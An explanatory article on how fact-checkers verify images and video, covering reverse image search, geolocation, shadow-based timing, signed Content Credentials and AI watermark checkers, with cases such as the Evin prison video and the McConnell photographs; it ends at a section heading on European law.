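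The account's owner could be a skilled liar, so fact-checkers compare any answer with what the footage shows. They also need to consider the person's safety. Tonglet and colleagues warn that publishing the results of a trace can put the source at risk, which matters especially when someone has filmed soldiers or police. If the person doesn't reply, fact-checkers can infer little about the footage, because witnesses may be frightened, injured or offline.

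### Which questions fact-checkers manage to answer

Tonglet and colleagues organised their dataset around five questions that a widely used verification guide recommends:

- Has the image appeared before (provenance)?
- Who took or created it (source)?
- When did they take it (date)?
- Where did they take it (place)?
- Why did they take it (motive)?

The motive is the photographer's reason for taking the picture, not the reason someone later misused it. One photo that supposedly showed a civil war in northern Ethiopia was taken to publicise a 2019 joint exercise by US and Ethiopian troops.

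The dataset contains 1,676 images that Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan checked between 2019 and 2023. Each of the five questions had an answer in at least 68% of the articles, and 87% of the articles answered three or more. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract the answers. Three students reviewed a sample of 50 articles and, by majority vote, judged 94% to 100% of the extractions correct, depending on the question.

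Reverse image search was by far the most common method, mentioned in 86% of the articles. Only about 2% mentioned geolocation (working out a place from visible details). Articles don't always list every method, though. More than a tenth of the images came from news agencies. Most of the images were fairly recent, typically from the year given in the false caption or the two or three years before it.

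The 68% figure overstates how often a fact-checker can answer these questions about a new image, because investigations that find nothing often go unpublished. The dataset also ends in 2023 and contains few AI-generated images. If an image is fully generated, the questions of when and where it was taken have no answer, but it still has a creator and a first upload.

### What AI changes about an empty search

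When a search finds no earlier copy, the footage may be a new recording or a newly generated scene. An empty search is about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it doesn't help to decide between them. A fact-checker who treats it as a sign of authenticity will accept new AI fakes.

A search that finds no earlier copies doesn't prove the footage is new. Suppose half the images a fact-checker examines have earlier copies online, and the engine finds 66% of those, as Google's did in the test by Tonglet and colleagues. About a quarter of the empty searches would then involve old images. If the engine found only 26%, the rate Yu and colleagues measured for video, the share would be about 43%.

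Searching for earlier copies can still expose AI-generated scenes, because people reuse them as they do real footage. After floods and mudslides killed at least 616 people in Nepal on 26 August 2026, a video of an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety spread online. According to Borkotoky, fact-checkers found that it had been online since 9 August and that people had earlier said it showed Assam. The date proved that the video didn't show the Nepal floods, and a detector later identified it as AI-generated.

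Once someone has published a fact check, AI images may be easier to look up than real photos with false captions. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, searches for AI images returned better results, although the difference was statistically clear only for Google's list of visually similar images. One possible reason is that a generated image has no earlier history, so most pages that show it are about the false claim.

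A fact-checker can search for the original recording of AI-edited footage and play the two side by side. The comparison works only with the recording that the forger used. In one test by Yu and colleagues, AI-generated faces replaced those of three instructors in a first-aid training video. An automated system found the original video and correctly identified all three replacements. When allowed more searches, it also found an unrelated Red Cross tutorial, mistook differences between the two lessons for signs of forgery, and identified only one of the replacements.

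People can do this with some success. Three researchers with video-editing experience searched the web to investigate 54 of the manipulated videos. In the 18 that AI had altered, they identified 65% of the changes and fully explained eight of the videos. These were difficult cases, because Yu and colleagues had kept only fakes that two leading AI models couldn't detect from the video alone. A forger can defeat the method by starting from a private recording that nobody else can find.

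### When missing corroboration counts against a claim

If a search for the clip finds nothing, a fact-checker can look for other evidence of the event. As in the Lewandowski case, finding none counts heavily against a claim only if a real event would almost certainly have left some. That depends on how many people with cameras were present, whether they could upload what they filmed, how much time has passed, and whether the fact-checker searched in the right languages and places.

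The lack of a second recording is much stronger evidence against an event in a crowded place than against one in a remote place. Suppose someone posts the only known video of an event that has a 50% chance of having happened. If the video shows a crowded city square, there might be a 99% chance that a second recording of a real event would have surfaced by now, so finding none would cut the probability that the event happened to about 1%. If the video shows a remote valley, where the chance of a second recording was only 20%, finding none would cut the probability to about 44%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody would fabricate a second recording of a false event.

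In March 2026, posts claimed that Iran had sunk the US aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and shared a video that supposedly showed it. Tuquero points out that people close to such an attack would have seen it and might have filmed it, yet PolitiFact found no credible report of one. The lack of reports was stronger evidence against the claim than the lack of other videos. Footage could be scarce because a ship at sea has few bystanders and a navy can restrict what its sailors post. But a carrier has a crew of thousands, whose families would soon notice that they were missing, and Iran would have had every reason to publish proof. PolitiFact also found that the deck markings in the video didn't match those in photographs of the real ship.

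The upload date was much better evidence that the caption was false than the lack of news reports about the elephant in Nepal. With close to 2,000 people missing, reporters could easily have overlooked one rescue in a mountain valley. Fact-checkers were still right to treat the lack of coverage as a reason to look further.

Censorship makes a lack of other footage weaker evidence against a clip, even in a crowded city. If a government cuts off the internet or arrests people who film, a real massacre may produce one smuggled clip and no local news coverage. An official denial adds little if officials would deny the event whether or not it happened. Fact-checkers then have to rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on local people being able to post, such as satellite images or interviews with people who have left the area.

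### Whether searching helps ordinary people

Many media-literacy campaigns tell people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, using five experiments with American adults. Participants judged recent news articles, and the researchers encouraged or required some participants to search first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to establish which were false.

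In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to rate a false article as true. The increase was 5.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 10.7 in the last. In the second, participants judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed their answer to false or misleading. The effect remained when other participants searched for the same articles three to six months after publication.

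The search results may explain this. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' searches. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. For one article, which warned of an "engineered famine", searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while those with "famine" alone never did. Participants chose their own search terms, so this doesn't prove that the results changed their beliefs. The finding is still a good reason to record a claim's exact wording but search in neutral terms.

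Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the two experiments that compared separate groups of people, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so searching didn't make people worse at telling them apart. In the other three, where people had given an answer before searching, belief in false articles rose more. The experiments used text articles, though, and a reverse image search that finds an older copy of a photo gives a more direct answer than a list of articles on the same topic.

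Other research is more encouraging. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online. Their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9, though they had found the videos fairly unconvincing to begin with. A trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, taught one group to investigate a source by consulting other sites and another to search for evidence about a claim. Both lessons produced small improvements in telling true from false, some too small to distinguish from chance, and neither backfired. Two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed measurably from people who had received no lesson.

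Motivation to search may matter more than knowing how. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that methods such as reverse image search take time and effort for every suspect image. In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewards would help in a study of about 1,420 Americans, most of whom saw a short lesson on reverse image search. The participants then judged four posts with real photos, two of which had false captions. People who had the lesson but no reward rated the true and false captions about equally accurate on average.

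Paying participants a dollar for each image they searched improved their score by 0.29 points on a scale from −4 to 4, but that advantage had largely disappeared a week later. In the later test, people who had instead earned money or a badge for correct answers scored about a quarter of a point higher than those who had received no reward. Four of the six posts in that test were the same as before, so some participants may have remembered the answers. All participants used a desktop or laptop computer, because reverse image search is harder on a phone, where many people see viral posts.

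## Establishing where and when footage was recorded

When a search for earlier copies finds nothing, or turns up conflicting accounts of where a video comes from, fact-checkers can use details in the footage to work out where it was recorded (geolocation) and when (chronolocation). Both methods compare the footage with independent records, such as satellite images, street photographs and weather reports.

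### Finding a street in Java

In September 2025, fact-checkers in Britain came across a video on X of women in niqabs, veils that leave only the eyes visible, walking past a tall brick wall. The caption gave the location as London. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) explains how its staff found the street.

A reverse image search led them to a TikTok video tagged with the name of Al Fatah Temboro, an Islamic boarding school on the Indonesian island of Java. The tag was only one account's claim against another's, so they tried to find the wall on a map.

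Geolocation starts with a list of fixed features. One viral clip showed only the end of a wall, some trees and a few blurry buildings. Better clips of the same place also showed a tiled building with green lintels around its windows, an angled entrance in the wall and a fairly straight street. Features like these are more useful than shop signs or parked cars, which change too often. Bellingcat (2023), a group that investigates using public sources, matched one junction to Google Street View by its layout, even though the fountain there was dry and the corner shop had a different name. It helps to write the list before opening a map, since someone who already has a street in mind will tend to notice the features that fit.

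The next step is to narrow the area, which Full Fact had already done with the TikTok tag. Without such a lead, a fact-checker can use the language on signs or the side of the road that cars drive on. Bellingcat also built a tool that searches OpenStreetMap, a free map edited by volunteers, for places where chosen features occur close together. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives the example of a church near a bridge near a petrol station. GPS coordinates in the original file would be quicker to use, but platforms usually remove them, and the investigation guide Exposing the Invisible warns that people can easily falsify them.

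Full Fact then compared its list with satellite images of Temboro and found a matching street on the east side of the school campus. Street View photos of it also matched the video.

The relative positions of features are more useful for locating footage than the features themselves. Many mosques have a dome and a minaret, but the angle between the two looks different from each direction. *Building expertise through UGC verification* describes how an investigator placed a video from a Libyan town by comparing the positions of a minaret, a dome and a nearby wall with a satellite image. If two objects line up in the picture, the camera must have been on the straight line through both of them on the map. A second pair that lines up gives another line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross.

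The last step is to look for a mismatch. Full Fact had earlier given ChatGPT stills from similar clips and asked for coordinates. These led to the gates of the school's dormitories, which matched one of the other clips but not the viral video, filmed on a different street. Even when several features match, the video could show a similar street nearby. But one fixed feature in the wrong place rules a location out, unless it has been rebuilt since the reference photo was taken. The search took hours, which is partly why fact-checkers rely on reverse image search when they can.

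### Calculating the time from a shadow

A fact-checker who knows where the camera stood and which way it pointed can work out the time of day from shadows. Suppose a video filmed in Tehran in mid-June shows a person 1.8 metres tall with a shadow 2.5 metres long. These lengths give the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon.

elevation = arctan(1.8 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 35.8°

The elevation depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day.

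sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(H)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that date, about 23.3° north in mid-June. H is the angle through which the Earth turns between the moment of recording and solar noon, when the sun is highest. Tehran's latitude is about 35.7° north, so the equation becomes:

0.584 = 0.231 + 0.746 × cos(H)

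This makes cos(H) about 0.474 and H about 61.7°. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so the video was recorded 4 hours 7 minutes before or after solar noon. Solar noon in Tehran in mid-June is at about 12:05, so the time was either 7:58 or 16:12. The two can be told apart by the direction of the shadow, which would point almost due west in the morning and almost due east in the afternoon.

| Shadow of a 1.8 m person, Tehran, mid-June | Sun's elevation | Time from solar noon | Possible clock times |
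|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 m | 44.2° | 3 h 25 min | 8:40 or 15:30 |
| 2.50 m | 35.8° | 4 h 7 min | 7:58 or 16:12 |
| 2.75 m | 33.2° | 4 h 19 min | 7:46 or 16:24 |

A shadow 10% longer changes the estimated time by about 13 minutes. The error would be the same if the fact-checker measured the shadow correctly but the person was really 1.64 metres tall. Only the ratio of height to shadow length matters, so an upright post of unknown height works too, but sloping ground and the camera's perspective can distort the ratio. Free tools such as SunCalc do the calculation and draw the shadow's direction on a map.

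Shadow analysis is better at ruling out a claimed time than at establishing an exact one. In mid-December the sun over Tehran never rises above about 31°, so a 1.8-metre person's shadow is never shorter than 3 metres, and a 2.5-metre shadow rules that month out. The 2.5-metre shadow can't distinguish mid-June from mid-July, because it occurs at nearly the same time of the afternoon in both.

To find the date, fact-checkers compare the weather with local reports and look for advertisements, building work or damage that they can date. A timestamp in the corner of the picture is weak evidence because anyone can add one. For the Reuters Institute article *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation using publicly available material), three staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS edited a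 photo of a shopping mall in Kut, Iraq, taken after a fire in July 2025. They used AI to make the building look intact again and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. Someone who knew about the fire would see that the intact building did not match the date.

### The Tajrish video

Investigators have long assumed, in the words of the Reuters Institute article, that "If you can locate it, it is more likely to be real." That made sense when the usual problem was a false caption, which a location check can expose. Experts disagreed about a video from Tehran when they were checking it for a different kind of falsehood.

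At about 15:30 on 15 June 2025, during Israel's 12-day war with Iran, two explosions about a second apart hit a crowded part of Tajrish, in northern Tehran. One struck the upper floors of a building. The other, among cars at a junction, left a large crater and broke a water main, which flooded the street. Iran reported 18 deaths, according to *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (Sinaiee, 2025). Israel's military announced the next day that it had killed senior Iranian intelligence officers in operations that included the Tajrish area. It later declined to comment on the explosions.

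On 3 July, Iranian state television aired a 12-second clip, apparently from a traffic camera, in which a second blast throws vehicles into the air. Some social media users said it was AI-generated. BBC Persian (2025) compared it with images published on the day of the strike and others from several days later, when repairs were under way, and concluded it was authentic. Factnameh also judged it genuine after comparing it with other images of the area. One investigator worked out the exact coordinates of both strikes.

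WITNESS also runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of specialists who examine suspected AI fakes. Some of its tools found evidence of generative AI in the clip. Its experts noticed patches of blurring that could have come from inpainting, in which a model fills in part of a picture. They also thought the explosion affected the motorcycles and the people crossing the road unnaturally. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, found no conclusive signs of fakery. The clip was a recording of a screen playing the CCTV footage, and it had no metadata that might have helped. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) called the case unresolved in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*.

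Nobody in this dispute denied that the strikes happened. The investigators who located the clip showed that it depicted the right junction, but this could not rule out an edit, because a version with altered motorcycles would still show the same buildings. The BBC's comparison was a stronger test, since a forger would have had to make both explosions match the damage they left. But photos of that damage had been online for more than two weeks by 3 July, so a forger could have copied it.

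The release date therefore affects how much the comparison proves. According to Alimardani and Gregory and the Reuters Institute article, state media circulated the clip on 15 June, which would have left a forger only hours to work. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) also gives 3 July, and BBC Persian called the video new on 4 July, so 3 July is more likely.

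The evidence that the clip was manipulated is not strong either. Filming a screen and compressing the result can also blur parts of a picture, and few people know how a motorcycle should move in a missile blast. Both accounts that treat the question as unresolved come from staff of WITNESS, whose group raised the doubts. The clip is more likely genuine than not, but confirming that would probably take the camera's original file or a second recording of the same moment.

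### The Evin prison video

Eight days after the Tajrish strike, on 23 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A six-second black-and-white video posted on X seemed to be security-camera footage of an explosion destroying the entrance gate. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or referred to the video, then deleted it and added disclaimers.

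DW's *Fact check* (2025) concluded that a video said to show Israel's June attack on Evin prison was probably AI-generated from an old photograph, even though the gate matched real pictures of the prison and Israel had confirmed the attack. A picture of the entrance published in 2023 had the same missing tiles and bare shrubs. But Evin's shrubs are in full leaf in June, as photos taken after the attack confirmed. A fact-checker who only located the gate would have missed the seasonal mismatch and accepted the video.

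Farid thought the forger had probably used an image-to-video generator, which takes a still picture and generates video that continues from it. Heavy compression made the video hard to examine forensically. CBS News reported that experts had noticed other errors, including an incorrect sign above the door.

In the first minutes after the fake video was posted, a fact-checker would have had almost no real footage to compare it with. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18, and an X account posted the video at 12:05. The earliest genuine video of the aftermath that Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) found on X appeared a minute later. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, they traced the fake to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which they judged was most likely run by an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. They took the timing of the post as a sign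 that the operators knew about the attack in advance.

The fake video also misrepresented Israel's real bombing of Evin. It showed a clean explosion at the gate, which suited Israel's description of a symbolic strike on a place of oppression. The bombs also damaged courts and a prosecutor's office, and killed prisoners, visiting relatives and people nearby. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80.

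A video can therefore show a real place and a real event without being a genuine recording. A video generated from a photograph of the gate will match the gate about as well as a genuine recording does, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish the two. The same match would be strong evidence against a claim that someone filmed the video in another city. How much a location match proves depends on which falsehood the fact-checker is trying to rule out.

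### Whether generators can reproduce a real street

Some defenders of geolocation reply that Evin was an easy case for a forger because the camera stayed on a view that someone had already photographed. Without such a photograph, a generator has to invent the street. The Reuters Institute article acknowledges that video models generally can't yet recreate a real location well enough to pass a rigorous check.

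*GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tested six image generators on 112 stretches of street in 25 cities. Each generator received the name of a street, its neighbourhood and its city, and produced four pictures. Software then compared every picture with real photos of the requested street and of up to four other places, usually including two streets in the same city. The requested street was the best match for 40% of the generated pictures, compared with 86% of real photos set aside for the test.

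Even the 40% probably overstates how well the models could depict individual streets. When Tan replaced the street and neighbourhood in the prompt with the wrong ones, the pictures still matched the original street about 34% of the time. The software would score about the same if it could recognise the city but had to guess among three of its streets. Pictures made from a city name alone often had plausible vegetation and street widths but missed the kerbs, lane markings and positions of poles. Fact-checkers compare these details, so they could probably reject many pictures that the software accepted.

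However, the six models date from 2023 and 2024, and they worked only from text. A forger can give a newer model photographs of the place. *CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a video generator that takes the weather and traffic from one starting image and the buildings from Street View. It can produce videos several minutes long that follow a chosen route. In one demonstration, the starting image came from Westminster Bridge in London, a city the researchers had kept out of the training data. As the virtual camera turned left, the model showed Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament, whereas Google's Veo generator invented the surroundings.

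That was a research system built with Google's permission to use its Street View archive, but similar tools have begun to reach the public. In May 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced that subscribers to a $200-a-month Google service could generate explorable scenes starting from real places in the United States. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* noted soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in early examples. A fact-checker could still catch such errors in a long, sharp video, but they would be harder to see in a few seconds of grainy CCTV.

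A detailed match with a real place is therefore still evidence that the footage wasn't generated from text alone. It is weaker evidence that the footage is real where good public photographs exist, because forgers can use the same pictures that make matching easiest for fact-checkers. More useful evidence comes from details that were not public when the footage appeared, such as new roadworks that a reporter photographs the next day. A forger working from last year's Street View would have to guess these details and might leave in outdated ones, as the maker of the Evin video did with the winter shrubs.

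Details that establish where and when footage was recorded don't help when someone has edited a real recording. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) cites the verification expert Henk van Ess, who describes pictures that are authentic except for one change, such as a different badge on a soldier's uniform.

### Faked maps and satellite images

Geolocation also assumes that the reference images are real. On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its collection of satellite, aerial and 3D imagery. Van Ess used it that day to create images of a bomb-damaged hospital in Gaza and a nuclear facility in Iran. Geoawesome's *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* explains that the tool built the invented scenes from real imagery and placed them at real coordinates. Google withdrew the feature after a day, according to Malwarebytes'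 *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026).

Investigators often publish a Google Earth screenshot beside a frame of the video as proof of where it was filmed, as BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* points out. A reader can't tell from the screenshot whether someone has altered it. Fact-checkers can reduce this problem by publishing the coordinates and the date of the satellite image, so readers can open the map themselves.

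People were already faking satellite images by other means. During the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times* shared one that supposedly showed heavy damage to the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. BBC Verify found that it closely resembled a genuine satellite photo from February 2025, with the same vehicles in the same positions, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. The outlines of the buildings would have matched any map, but vehicles at a working base are unlikely to stay in the same places for a year. Checks like this need recent images for comparison, and these have become harder to get. Abu-Fadel reports that Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

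## Checking for watermarks and signed metadata

Some files carry evidence of their origin. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of how it made or changed a picture, and an AI generator can hide a watermark in the pixels or sound. A fact-checker can look for both in a minute or two. The earliest and least altered copy is the best one to test, because copying can destroy either kind of mark.

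### How a camera or program signs a file

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. The coalition calls the records Content Credentials.

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support the standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports it, the camera calculates a cryptographic hash, a short number derived from the file's data. Unlike an image-matching fingerprint, the hash changes completely if even one pixel changes.

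The camera then writes a manifest, a list of statements about the picture, such as which device took it and when. The manifest includes the hash, which ties it to that picture. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the manufacturer.

If the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program records the crop in a new manifest, calculates a new hash and adds its own signature. The earlier manifest can stay in the file, so the record may run from the camera to publication.

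To validate the record, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, then checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from a trusted organisation. The hashes won't match if someone has changed the pixels without recording the change, and the signature check will fail if someone has changed the manifest.

The hash can't cover the part of the file that holds the manifest, so it leaves out a range of data. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, objects that validators can't detect changes within that range and argues that they should detect a change anywhere in the file, including in other metadata. Valid credentials therefore may not protect an ordinary date field elsewhere in the same file.

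A valid signature also doesn't make the signed statements true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that someone could validly sign a manifest that credits an AI-generated picture to a human. Young, Vaughan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A date added automatically by a well-secured camera deserves more trust than one typed in by a user. But even a well-secured camera can photograph a fake on a screen, and its record of having taken a photograph would be correct.

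### How an invisible watermark works

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely used invisible watermark that fact-checkers can test for. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that a program called the encoder adds the watermark after a generator has made the picture, and a matching decoder later checks for it. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, other companies can use it with their own generators.

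A much simpler watermark illustrates the principle. Suppose the encoder has a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of a picture's million pixels. The encoder makes every +1 pixel one level brighter and every −1 pixel one level darker on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change nobody would notice. To test a picture, the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its +1 or −1 and averages the results.

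score = average of (pixel brightness × pattern value)

In an unmarked picture, bright and dark pixels fall about equally on +1 and −1, so the score is close to 0. In a marked picture, the small changes all push the score the same way, so it is close to 1. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels across the picture, chance would usually move the score by about 0.05 (50 divided by the square root of a million), and a score of 1 is 20 times that.

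The designer still has to choose how high a score counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.25, five times the usual chance variation, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. But if heavy compression erased nine-tenths of the pattern, a marked picture would score about 0.1 and the detector would miss it. Cropping and resizing move the remaining pixels out of line with the pattern, so the detector can also miss the mark unless it can realign them.

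SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but its decoder still has to distinguish a faint signal from chance. *SynthID-Image* lists problems with using watermarks at large scale, including how to decide what counts as a positive result and when the system should give no answer.

Signed metadata can describe an edit in detail, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the picture. A watermark can survive the screenshot but holds much less information, so *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using it to reconnect a copied picture with a fuller record stored elsewhere.

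### What each result means

| Result of the check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials from a camera | The camera took the picture, and any later edits are in the record | Whether the scene was staged and whether the caption is true |
| Valid credentials from an AI tool | The tool generated or edited the picture | Whether the claim made with it is false |
| Broken credentials | Something in the file changed after signing | Who changed it, and whether the change matters |
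| AI watermark | A particular company's tool generated or edited the picture | How much the tool changed |
| No mark of any kind | Very little | Whether the picture came from a camera or a generator |

The Full Fact study roughly shows how little the last result proves. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found some kind of mark on 36 of the 112 items in which fact-checkers confirmed or suspected AI. They considered these marks the strongest evidence of artificial origin. Eighteen came from Google's Gemini, including 13 that were detectable only with SynthID. Four came from Grok, three from OpenAI's video generator Sora, and one each from Runway, InShot and Unreal. The other eight were written disclaimers or usernames that didn't identify a tool.

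If 36 of 112 AI items carry a mark, the other 76 (68%) don't. Suppose a fact-checker starts with a 24% chance that an item involves AI, the share among Full Fact's checks, and assumes that real photos never carry a mark.

chance of AI after finding no mark = (0.24 × 0.68) ÷ (0.24 × 0.68 + 0.76 × 1) ≈ 18%

The search has lowered the chance that the photo is AI-generated only from 24% to 18%. Testing only for SynthID and finding nothing would lower it even less, to about 22%, if that test finds a mark on 13 of every 112 AI items. Finding the watermark would raise the chance from 24% to more than 99%, even if the test wrongly flagged one real photo in 10,000 (an invented rate).

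| Share of AI items with a mark that the check can find | Chance of AI after finding none, starting from 24% |
|---|---|
| 12% (SynthID alone in the Full Fact items) | 22% |
| 32% (any mark in the Full Fact items) | 18% |
| 80% (invented) | 6% |
| 95% (invented) | 1.6% |

The 32% figure could be too low or too high. Full Fact was certain or nearly certain of AI in only 46 of the 112 items. If some of the others didn't involve AI, the share of AI items with a mark was higher than 32%. But a watermark can make an inconclusive investigation publishable, so marked items are probably over-represented among published checks. The sample ended in March 2026, before OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images, so marks are likely to be more common now.

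The average watermarking rate for AI images may not apply to a particular picture. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark, or crop out a visible one, so even if 95% of all AI images carried a watermark, the share among deliberate political fakes could be much lower.

### The companies' checkers

By autumn 2026, anyone could test a file with free tools from several large companies. In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025) that the Gemini app could tell users whether Google's AI had generated or edited an image. Google extended the checks to its search engine and Chrome in May 2026. Tarre reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) that Google had by then watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos.

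On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which other developers use to access its models. It did so because the Content Credentials it had attached to its images since 2024 can be lost, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI released a public checker at the same time as the watermark and extended both to audio in July. Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA have also worked with Google on adopting SynthID, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

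Meta and TikTok use their own watermarks. TikTok started adding one in late 2025 because creators' AI labels can disappear when someone reuploads a video elsewhere. TikTok (2025) said only it could read the watermark, so outsiders couldn't test for it until the company launched a public checker in summer 2026.

| Checker | What it looks for | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID and Content Credentials | Images, video and audio |
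| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials from OpenAI's tools | Images and audio |
| Meta | Meta's Content Seal watermark | Images, video and audio |
| TikTok | Content Credentials and watermarks from the tools of its parent company, ByteDance | Images and video |

EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, surveyed these tools and found that each worked only on its own company's content. A fact-checker who doesn't know where an image came from therefore has to try them all. OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video, so some journalists test screenshots from a clip. The tools find no watermark in images made before the company introduced one. When OpenAI's tool finds no mark, it doesn't report that the image came from somewhere else.

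Changes to a picture can hide its watermark. EBU Spotlight found that Google's checker failed to recognise a Google AI image in a photo of a screen displaying it. Meta had said that its Content Seal watermark remained in place "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted", according to OODA Loop's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*. In July 2026 Reuters tested that claim with 40 images from Meta's new generator, Muse Image. Meta's checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal, GDN Online reported.

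With only 40 images, the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be about 40% to 70%. Even a 40% failure rate would matter to a fact-checker. If an image is equally likely to have come from Muse Image or a camera, and the checker misses 55% of cropped images, a negative result on a crop still leaves a 35% chance that Muse Image made it. A negative result on the full image would be much stronger evidence for the camera, since the checker missed none of the originals, so it helps to run a reverse image search for an uncropped copy before testing the file.

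Detectors that look for traces of AI other than watermarks can check images from tools that don't add them, but they make different kinds of errors than watermark detectors do.

### The two McConnell photographs

The fake photograph of Mitch McConnell on life support, which an X account posted on 7 July 2026, spread about seven weeks after OpenAI adopted SynthID. Payne (2026) ran the image through OpenAI's checker, which found the watermark, and reported the result in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Payne also noticed tubes that merged into one another and distorted machines in the background, and found no credible news report that the senator was on life support.

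The watermark had survived screenshots and reposts on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. If someone had made the same image with OpenAI's tools in April, it would have carried only Content Credentials, which the first screenshot would have removed. Fact-checkers would then have had to rely on the tubes and the missing news reports.

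On 12 July, McConnell's office released the genuine photograph, which shows the senator sitting beside his wife, Elaine Chao, and holding a newspaper. Some social media users said AI had made it, while others said it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. McCullough (2026) checked both claims for PolitiFact in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*. The OpenAI and Google checkers found no mark, which proved little either way. Forensic specialists Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid examined the image by other methods and found no evidence of AI.

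The best evidence about the date was the newspaper, whose layout matched the sports page of The Washington Post for 12 July 2026, so an unaltered photo couldn't have been taken in 2023. Payne (2026), in *Mitch McConnell Photo Released In July 2026 Has NOT Been Publicly Available*, adds that a reverse image search found no sign that anyone had published the picture three years earlier. Getty Images had May 2023 photos of McConnell in the same red checked shirt, but they showed him at the Capitol in a suit jacket, and the new picture didn't appear to be a copy or an edit of them.

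The newspaper is weaker evidence about whether AI was involved, because a forger could have added that day's page to an older or generated picture. The forensic examinations mattered for that reason, although examiners could only report finding no traces of forgery. A file signed by the camera would have been positive evidence that a camera took the photo. So would a second photo of the same scene from someone else, but McConnell's office was the only source.

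Some of the evidence against the photo was fake. One X user posted a sharp close-up of garbled newspaper text, supposedly enlarged from the page in McConnell's hand. Lead Stories' *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* (2026) points out that zooming in on the real photo only makes the blurry text larger. Stamm told PolitiFact that distance, viewing angle and ordinary camera compression could explain the blur. Anyone could have shown that the close-up was fake by enlarging the same spot in the original photo.

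### What European law requires

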